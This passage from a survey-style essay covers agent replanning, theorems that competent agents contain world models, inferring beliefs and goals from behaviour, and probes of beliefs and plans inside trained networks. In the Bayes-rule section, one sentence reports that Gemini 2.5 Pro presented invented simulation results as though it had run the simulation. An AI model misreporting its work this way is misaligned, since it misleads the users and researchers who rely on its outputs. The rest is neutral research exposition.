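Planning at every step used about 70 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as never planning, for almost the same reward. Planning every four steps did better than either. The differences in performance are modest, but the same pattern appeared when the model had to find its way through a network it could only partly see. There, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often, apparently because each new plan could send it in a different direction. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

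The best planning frequency depended on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the network task the more it planned, perhaps because the task was easy enough for it without a plan. These models are now old, so the numbers matter less than the pattern.

A model told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained a much smaller model to choose when to plan. It first learned from examples with plans at varying intervals, then practised the game with reinforcement learning. The first stage was essential, because a model that skipped it scored lower when it could plan (0.210) than when it couldn't (0.274).

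The game pauses while the model reasons, so these results don't show the effects of delay that concerned Bratman and colleagues. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that conventional training for reasoning also holds the environment still. When the environment keeps changing, even a fast planner can be too slow. In route-finding tests for *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026), planning took milliseconds. But in about 11% of cases on the two harder maps, the plan stayed valid for less time than it took to compute, so an agent that just kept replanning could be stuck at the start forever.

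*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes a way round this that uses two language models at once. One works on a long plan, while the other has to act on time, using the latest observation and whatever part of the plan exists so far. If the designer gives the acting model more time, it can adapt better, but the planning model has less time to produce a plan.

Frequent replanning sometimes improves results substantially. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller that pushed a block across a surface succeeded in an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, but only 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. The controller used a learned model of how the block moves, not a language model. Small errors in such a model's predictions probably build up quickly, and each new plan starts from the block's actual position.

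Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, found a weaker effect when models that process both images and text planned how a robot arm should sort objects. Replanning every two steps had the highest success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, but the advantage was statistically significant in only two. Nothing moved in these tests unless the robot moved it, so frequent replanning was less useful than it would be in a busy kitchen.

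How far ahead an agent plans matters, as does how often it replans. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned all the way to the goal, guessing what they hadn't seen, with agents that planned only as far as their knowledge allowed. Both solved about the same share of problems. In a set of mazes, the guessing agents needed about 40% fewer model calls if they had useful statistics, such as that one room was west of another 83% of the time. They also made many more failed attempts, partly because they treated such statistics almost as facts. Without the statistics, guessing saved few calls.

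Guessing is therefore reasonable when a failed step does little harm, but the hospital robot should not test its guesses on patients. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) similarly reports that, for well-defined tasks with data, planning the whole task at the start and replanning only when needed was as accurate as planning a little at a time and used fewer tokens.

An agent can also replan when something surprises it, instead of at fixed intervals. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replanned when its partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. In most cases it replanned only a few times per episode. Other rules, such as replanning every ten steps, could earn similar rewards but typically needed tens of replans or more than a hundred. The result resembles what Kinny and Georgeff found when their agents replanned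 after a target disappeared.

### Repairing, replacing or abandoning a plan

When something goes wrong, an agent can repair its plan, make a new one or give up the goal. Tewari (2026) models this choice in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*. Repair takes more resources as the damage spreads through the plan, while a new plan takes the same amount however bad the damage is. In the basic model, the agent should therefore repair a plan when the damage is slight and replace it when the damage is extensive. If even a new plan would be worth less than the resources it takes, the agent should repair the old one only while that is still worthwhile, and otherwise give up the goal.

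The damage includes every later step that relies on a broken one. If one of a plan's n steps breaks at random, the average number of steps the agent has to check is

1 + R/n,

where R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. In the robot's repaired five-step plan, unlocking the cupboard and putting the key down both depend on taking the key, lifting the box depends on both of them, and carrying it to the bedside depends on lifting it. There are nine such pairs, so a random failure affects 2.8 of the five steps on average. With five unrelated errands, it would affect only one. The robot should therefore be quicker to replace a plan whose steps form a chain.

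Tewari adds a penalty for changing a plan that others rely on. If a nurse has cleared a corridor for the robot, taking a new route wastes the nurse's work, so the robot may do better to keep a repaired plan that is slightly worse than a new one. Tewari proves that if making new plans required no resources, other people's reliance on an old plan would be the only reason left to keep it.

That conclusion assumes that the agent's new plan is the best one available, although an appendix allows for failures. Paglieri and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption matters a lot. In their game, planning at every step did worse than planning every four steps, even though it caused no delay and no other agent relied on the plan. If an agent's plans vary in quality, keeping a reasonable one avoids the risk of replacing it with a worse one.

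An agent can use its old plan when it makes a new one. Wang and colleagues compared models that started afresh with models that were given their previous plan and told which of its steps had worked. The models given the old plan did better in 21 of 24 comparisons, 13 of them statistically significant. They broke fewer of the task's rules they had previously followed, but also tended to correct fewer of the mistakes already in the plan.

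## What an agent's success shows about its beliefs and goals

The hospital robot has beliefs because its designers gave it a place to store them. Many machines work well without such a place. A simple robot vacuum cleaner can cover a floor by turning whenever it bumps into something. It has no map that could be wrong, and it can find a wall by driving until it hits one.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents could achieve a great deal with this approach, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write in *General agents contain world models* that Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of sensing and acting, without the agent learning an explicit representation of its surroundings. They add that agents trained without a world model have since learned a wide range of tasks, which seems to support him. But they also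 proved a theorem that limits how much an agent can achieve without knowing what its actions do.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. A world model here is a set of estimates of those probabilities, each with a limited error.

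The agent receives its goal as an instruction. The simplest goals are to reach some state, or to take some action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal made up of n such subgoals in sequence has *depth* n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may be told either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can estimate each transition probability p. The estimate p̂ satisfies

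|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101, and 0.0075 when n is 10,001.

The proof offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose cupboard A's door opens on half of all attempts, and a researcher who doesn't know this can only give the robot goals. The researcher asks it to do one of two things:

- Raise its left arm, and then have the door open at most k times in 50 attempts.
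- Raise its right arm, and then have the door open more than k times in 50 attempts.

Each attempt consists of two subgoals, trying the door and getting a particular result, so adding the arm movement gives this goal a depth of 101. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. It should raise its right arm when k is 0 and its left arm when k is 50, switching at the median number of openings, which is 25. The researcher divides 25 by 50 and gets 0.5.

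A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would also have to switch at exactly 25 in this example. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 23 to 27, which would give estimates from 0.46 to 0.54. The general bound is looser because it has to hold in every case.

Brooks's advice to consult the world doesn't help the robot here, because it must raise an arm before anyone has tried the door.

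The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. If p is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense while knowing almost nothing about rare accidents.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent first explored at random. The method then estimated the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with these average errors:

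| Steps of exploration | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the method still worked. The remaining error probably came mostly from what the agents had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts is off by about 0.03 on average.

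However, these agents had an explicit world model from the start and used it to plan. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model has one.

### Agents with narrower goals

Brooks's view holds up better for agents that aim only at the next step. To open a door in one step, a robot needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely. If it pushes instead of pulling, the chances of success could be 90% for pushing and 80% for pulling, or 2% and 1%, or the same for both. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, don't rule out any value for any single transition probability.

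Many agents fall between these two cases, because they look far ahead but have only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer learns about the environment from the best policy for a single reward function. If the observer starts out treating all environments as equally likely, the answer is exactly

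N log₂ m bits,

where N is the number of states and m is the number of actions. The reward can be anything that isn't the same in every state.

This follows from a symmetry between actions. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state also swaps those actions in the best policy, so every policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. A policy of this kind chooses one of m actions in each of N states, so there are mᴺ policies, and learning which one is best narrows the possible environments by a factor of mᴺ.

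Specifying which action to take in each state requires 2 bits for a thermostat with two states and two actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it requires about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment would need 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent that is perfect at one job may therefore have very little information about its surroundings.

An agent can also do better with a partial model of the world than with one that tries to cover everything. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents able to carry out instructions in ordinary language must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions that matter for what the user wants. In their tabletop robot tests, agents using partial models had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than agents using full models.

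### Coin tosses and hidden states

The theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that acts at random can hide some of what it knows. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise can succeed half the time whatever k is. No agent can do better than 100%, so this robot's failure rate on such goals is at most 0.5, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. Allowing random actions also weakens the guarantee. For the door, with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

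The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after the first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. There is no deadline, so it will eventually reach the door and try it as often as the goal requires. The goals also refer to what happens rather than what the agent observes, so it can achieve one without noticing. It only has to know which alternative is more likely.

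If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the environment. A deadline might also make the result false. This version of the theorem is therefore weak evidence that a real agent with poor sensors must understand its surroundings.

Cifuentes also shows that an observer can learn the same thing from much simpler goals. "At most 25 openings in 50 attempts" allows an enormous number of sequences, but goals that allow only two are enough. Suppose a lift stops at the right floor on 30% of attempts. A perfect agent would rather bet on three failures in a row (34%) than on one success, but would choose one success over four failures in a row (24%). These two choices show that the lift's probability of success is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

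Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes another approach to hidden states and requires the agent to do well only on average. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions would produce a certain observation. Nayebi proves that if the agent does well on average, its memory must distinguish between histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

For example, suppose the hospital robot has scanned twice and is now looking at two closed cupboards. The probability that the box is in A is 0.96 if both readings were "A" and only 0.09 if both were "B", but the robot's present view is the same in both cases. If it can't remember the readings and always bets on A, it will win 96% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. If it remembers them, it can bet on B in the second case and win 91% of the time instead.

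The robot doesn't have to remember the number 0.96 to do this, since "probably A" would be enough. Nayebi proves that bets like these don't generally reveal an agent's probabilities, because the best bet is the same at 60% as at 90%. An observer can narrow down the robot's probability by offering it a choice between betting on the box and a lottery with known odds. If the robot prefers the bet to a 90% lottery but prefers a 98% lottery to the bet, its probability is between 90% and 98%.

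Even exact transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose pushing a door and pulling it each work half the time. If they work on the same occasions, then whenever pushing fails, pulling would have failed too. If they work on opposite occasions, pulling would have worked. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent can choose well without knowing which case it is in. Nayebi's general point is that success requires an agent to make only the distinctions that its tasks test.

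### Beliefs that an observer reads into a thermostat

An older result seems much stronger. In the title of a 1970 paper, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps something within limits, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. They counted a regulator as a model if it behaved like a simplified copy of the system it controlled.

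Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't support the title of their 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Richens and colleagues add that it shows, under strong assumptions, only that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible doesn't act at random. A regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy this, and few people would call such a regulator a model of its environment.

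Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, but they use a different idea of a model. An observer first decides which states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some set of these good states has the property that, once the agent and environment are in the set, they never leave it. The observer then uses the two sets to interpret the agent:

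- The *belief map* gives, for each internal state of the agent, the environment states that can occur with it in the set they never leave.
- The *normative map* gives, for each internal state, the environment states that count as good.

Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 22 °C and on again when it falls to 20 °C. The observer counts temperatures from 19 to 23 °C as good. The thermostat and room can then go round a cycle forever, with the following interpretation:

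| Heater | What the thermostat "believes" | What it "wants" |
|---|---|---|
| On | The room is at 20 or 21 °C | 19 to 23 °C |
| Off | The room is at 21 or 22 °C | 19 to 23 °C |

These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. If the thermostat believes that the room is at 20 or 21 °C and then heats it, it should then expect the room to be at 21 or 22 °C. If the sensor reads 22 °C, the heater goes off, and the thermostat now believes that the room is at 21 or 22 °C, which is true but less exact than the reading. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied.

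The observer has a lot of freedom in how to describe the agent's beliefs, though. The thermostat would also keep the room within limits if it started with the heater on at any temperature from 19 to 22 °C, or off at any from 20 to 23 °C. An observer who uses this larger set of starting conditions will say that when the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is between 19 and 22 °C. Nothing in the thermostat makes one description more correct than the other. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

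The theorem even applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so has a single "belief" that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as clues come in. They don't yet have a way to measure how trivial an interpretation is, so the theorem shows that attributing beliefs to a successful regulator is always possible, but it doesn't show when doing so is worthwhile.

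### Information without a separate belief

The theorem by Richens and colleagues depends less on an observer's choices, because it recovers the real transition probabilities. But a simple table of answers could satisfy it. For the door, the table would have one entry for each value of k from 0 to 50, with "right arm" in the first 25 entries and "left arm" in the rest. A reader could work out the door's probability from where the entries change, but no entry would be about the door itself.

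Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses this model to plan, and they draw no conclusions about what the agent knows.

Whether an agent has a separate belief matters most when something changes. Suppose someone repairs the door, so that it now opens 90% of the time. An agent that stores this probability in one place can change one number, and its choices will then be right for every goal that involves the door. In the table, 20 entries are now wrong because the right place to switch has moved from 25 to 45. Many entries for other goals are also wrong, and correcting some of them doesn't correct the rest.

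*Belief-State Engine* (2026) sets out conditions for a belief in this stronger sense. It must be a belief state that the agent can update without revisiting its whole history, and that history must affect the agent's actions only through the belief. The hospital robot is designed to meet these conditions, but a policy can be competent without meeting them.

Limited memory is still a good practical reason to expect something better than a table. By Cifuentes's formula, even an environment with two states and two actions has roughly 10²⁴ goals of depth 10 that offer two alternatives. No agent could store a separate answer to each, so one that handles them all must compute its answers from something much smaller. A reusable record of what actions do is an obvious candidate. But the memory limit is not part of the theorem.

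An agent's world model need not be a separate part of the agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a policy and a world model as two uses of one joint distribution over actions and observations. A network that has learned to continue records of behaviour can serve as a policy by predicting the next action, or as a world model by predicting the next observation. Finding out how a particular network stores information requires looking inside it, for example by probing its internal activity.

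### Separating beliefs from desires

So far the observer has known what the agent was trying to do. Usually an observer has to infer an agent's beliefs and desires together, and different combinations can explain the same action. If the robot opens B, it may think the box is in B, or it may think the box is in A and not want to find it.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to solve this problem. It applies to an agent that ranks every possible way of assigning results to states of the world, such as "a prize if the box is in A, and nothing otherwise". The ranking must satisfy several axioms. For example, an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. If the axioms hold, there is exactly one set of probabilities and one utility scale for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, though the scale's zero point and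 unit can be chosen freely.

If a prize is worth the same to an agent wherever the box is, and the agent would rather have the prize depend on the box being in A than in B, it must think A more likely. The hospital robot is 60% sure of A and values success at 10 in either place, so choosing A is worth 6 and choosing B is worth 4. A second robot that is only 50% sure of A, but values success at 12 if the box is in A and at 8 if it is in B, gets the same 6 and 4. If all the second robot's utilities vary with the box's location in this 12 to 8 ratio, it will rank every option as the first robot does. Savage's uniqueness result excludes the second robot by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state.

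Savage's theorem is also about what an agent acts *as if* it believed. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. They also note that the theorem requires a ranking of all the agent's options, while a policy shows only which option the agent likes best.

Their theorem has a version closer to Savage's. It assumes that the agent would nearly always do well if its own model of the world were correct, rather than that the agent succeeds in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. This version requires less perfect rationality than Savage's axioms, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

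Preferences reveal even less in Richard Jeffrey's theory, the setting for Lewis's theorem about desire and belief. Because the value of a proposition there averages over the ways it could be true, two quite different agents can rank all propositions alike:

| | Early delivery | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's probability | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First agent's value | 1 | 0 | −1 |
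| Second agent's probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Second agent's value | 0.83 | 0 | −1.25 |

Each outcome's probability multiplied by its value is the same for both agents. For example, 0.25 × 1 and 0.3 × 0.83 are both about 0.25. Both agents rank "early or on time" above "on time", and "on time" level with "early or late", and they rank every other combination the same way too. But the first agent thinks early and late deliveries are equally likely, while the second thinks an early one is more likely. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences don't always determine even which of two things it considers more probable. They determine its probabilities fully only if its values have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

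Savage gets a stronger result than Jeffrey by assuming that the agent has more preferences. His agent must rank even options that nobody could offer, such as a late delivery that has all the good effects of an early one. Jeffrey's agent ranks only things it thinks might be true, which is more realistic but gives the observer less evidence.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Savage and Jeffrey both assume that the agent is rational. People and machines make mistakes, so an observer also has to work out how well the agent pursues its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't show this, even to an observer who knows the environment perfectly and can predict everything the agent will do.

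They describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose the hospital robot fetches the key, opens A and carries the box to the bedside. All of these explanations fit:

| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To deliver the box | It picks the best action for its goal |
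| To keep the box away from the bedside | It picks the worst action for its goal |
| To make exactly the movements it makes | It does whatever it wants most at each moment |
| Nothing | It makes those movements whatever it wants |

Watching the robot do other jobs may not help, because an observer can extend each explanation to cover them. If someone tries to serve an agent's goals based on this evidence, the result will be at least half as bad as the worst possible under at least one reward function that fits the behaviour.

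When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the goal and the way of choosing. The last two need little more than a description of the robot's movements, so they are among the simplest. A realistic account of a person, with particular wishes and weaknesses, is likely to be more complicated than the absurd ones. This part of their argument is only partly formal, because simplicity depends on the language of the description.

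An observer therefore has to assume something about the agent that its behaviour doesn't show. People routinely do this with each other. If a man keeps looking for his keys in a pocket he has already checked, they assume he is making a mistake, not that he likes searching an empty pocket. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share these assumptions. The behavioural test for intention by Ward and colleagues also relies on an assumption, namely that the system always adapts optimally.

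The world-model theorem avoids this problem only because the observer sets the goals and the theorem assumes that the agent is good at achieving them. Richens and colleagues work out a world model from an agent's policy and goals. They compare this with planning, which works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inferring an agent's goals from its policy and a world model. An agent's success at every goal people give it therefore reveals a lot about its environment, but not what the agent would do if nobody gave it a goal.

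We usually have evidence about an agent's beliefs and goals besides its behaviour. The engineer who wrote the hospital robot's planner can rule out the second explanation by checking in the code that the planner picks the action with the highest expected value, not the lowest. Nobody writes a trained network's planner, so its developers can't rule out the strange explanations this way. They know what the training rewarded, which makes some goals more plausible than others, but a system can learn to value a means for its own sake if its training happened to reward it.

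## Beliefs and plans inside trained neural networks

For each input, a trained neural network computes thousands of numbers called *activations*. None are labelled as beliefs or plans, so researchers have to search the activations for them. Their main tool is the *probe*, a simple formula that they fit to predict something, such as where a box is, from the activations. If a probe works on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

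### Belief states in transformers

A language model first learns to predict the next token of a text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network trained only to do this also keeps a belief state. One of their examples is a machine that repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the next digit is the random one and that the digit after it will be 0. If the observer sees "10" instead, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that has a 75% chance of being 1. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next digit could not tell these two cases apart.

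Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from two harder machines of this kind. For every input, they calculated the belief state of an ideal Bayesian observer and fitted a linear probe to predict it from the network's activations. The first machine has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The probe recovered nearly the same fractal from the activations. In the second machine, many belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the probe's points closely matched the distances between true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept more information than it needed to predict the next token.

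A probe may find information even in a network that has learned nothing, so *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) compares trained transformers with an untrained one. Shai and colleagues' results partly address this concern, because the fractal appeared only gradually during training. But they did not test whether the network uses these belief states or identify how it updates them. Their machines also had only three to five hidden states.

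Larger worlds raise the problem Pollock posed with his 300 propositions, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on the combined output of five independent processes, each with a belief state that takes two numbers to describe. A single belief state covering every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while five separate ones take 10. The network received only the combined tokens, but nearly all the variation in its activations fell within about 10 dimensions. When the processes were not quite independent, networks still began by tracking them separately, even though this was less accurate, and added more dimensions later. Networks seem to be biased at first toward representing most things as not directly affecting one another, which is also the assumption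 engineers build into Bayesian networks.

All of these networks learned artificial languages, but Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had learned from ordinary text. They gave it 1,000 random numbers with an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, then raised the average to 700. The model's predictions soon centred on 700, but they also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, just as a sensible observer would be unsure for a while after such a change.

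Sarfati and colleagues could also change the model's predictions by altering its activations. When they moved the activations in a straight line from the pattern for 300 towards the pattern for 700, the predictions along the way were far too spread out. Following the curved path on which the activations normally lie kept the spread about right. In this task, though, a belief about the source of the numbers is almost the same as a prediction of the next number, so this is weaker evidence of a separate belief than the result from Shai's second machine.

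In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to bring the test closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations towards one of eight unrelated features, arranged in a ring. At each token, the feature had a 5% chance of changing to one of its two neighbours. A smaller transformer then learned from these documents alone. A probe on the smaller transformer's activations identified the current feature 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the text had been produced.

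Most of that score may have little to do with tracking. Jerpelea trained another network on text in which the feature could jump to any of the other seven, and the probe for that network scored about 52% on the same documents. Recent words were often enough to reveal the current feature. The prediction step of a belief update requires knowing which feature tends to follow which, and that knowledge seems to have added only about five or six points.

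### Good predictions without the right laws

A network can also predict extremely well without learning the laws behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions of where the planets would go next had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This would have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law, but it did badly. When they searched for formulas that fitted its answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In three, the force did not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from the answers of a comparison model that was given the true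 masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict moves usually chose legal ones, but they often got the board wrong when trained to reconstruct it. The wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. We would expect this from Nayebi's theorem, since an agent has to make only the distinctions that its task tests.

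The result for planets depends heavily on how the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols. The network had to learn which symbols were next to each other, such as 3,500 and 3,501, and had only partly done so. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past path, as Kepler had done. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse, it came to represent Newton's forces.

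So transformers can learn the right law, but Liu and colleagues knew the law in advance. They limited the network to recent positions because, under Newton's law, a planet's next position depends only on its last two if the time between them is short. Someone studying an unknown system would not know which restrictions to choose.

### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

A language model can output probabilities, so researchers can test its beliefs without looking inside it. In 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues found that models gave different answers when the same evidence came in a different order, although the order should not affect a Bayesian's answer in such cases. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families, trained only to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem.

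Its measure compares each change in a model's beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule requires, given the probability the model itself assigns to the evidence under each hypothesis. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which uses the same measure for models playing games, stresses that the measure tests only self-consistency. Because it is a correlation, it can also miss updates that are too large or too small. For example, each reading from the hospital robot's scanner should multiply the odds for the cupboard it indicates by 4, but a robot that always multiplied them by 2 would still get a perfect score.

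Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ran a stricter test in invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six experiments. They told each model the starting probabilities and how likely each result was for each protein. The model then chose experiments and updated its probabilities after each result. Without written reasoning, five open-weight models updated badly, and the probability they gave the right protein ended more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian agent's. When three of the models could reason first, their probabilities were close to exact. Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal agent, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

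A harder version required integrals that have no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this and chose to estimate them by simulation, but it could not run one and reported invented results as though it had run it. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

These tests measure how well a model calculates when the probability of each result is known. Doctors and scientists usually have to estimate those probabilities too. To test whether models are consistent when they make their own estimates, Filbry and colleagues also had them play a version of Twenty Questions about animals. The researchers compared the probability a model gave each animal with one calculated from the model's own answers about what that animal is like. Reasoning improved consistency here too, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions.

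A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent between conversations. If it gives one team a 60% chance of winning a match and the other 50%, and one of them must win, anyone can profit by selling it a bet on each. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, nearly every model they tested was open to a Dutch book more than half the time. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, where the models could see their earlier answers, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

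This makes it unclear whose belief a stated probability is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) let a model reason and then continued the conversation in several separate branches. The model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs it holds in one conversation from those it holds in general. The paper also looked for models that call an event 60% likely but refuse a bet on it at two to one, even though they should expect to make money. Such mismatches were much rarer in the most capable models.

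### A Sokoban player that plans

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Solving these puzzles is PSPACE-complete, as is STRIPS planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, without being given a search procedure or a model of how boxes move.

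For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes did far better when given the network's activations than when given the board, so the network did most of the computation behind the predictions. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes for the player and from the boxes to the targets.

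Bush and colleagues could watch these routes develop. The network extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some cases it began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start, the network's plans became more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses at about the time the researchers could first detect plans with their probes.

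To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short solution and a long one. Without intervention, the player took the short one. The researchers then altered the network's activations to remove the short route from the plan and add the first step of the long one.

| What they changed | Player solved the level the long way | After random changes of the same size |
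|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These figures are for the last of the network's three layers. Changing a box's path in the first layer worked only 56% of the time.

This is the best evidence here that a network has a plan in the ordinary sense. The plan covers steps far in the future, the network revises it, and changing it changes what the player does. The plan consists of predictions about the player's own behaviour, which recalls the view that an intention is partly a belief about what one is going to do. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is the weakest, because it rests on selected examples.

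The network's design may also have helped it. It has a block of memory for each square and runs three rounds of computation before every move, which suits searching a grid. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network with a more ordinary design and in a second game, but they say it is still unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Planning in language models

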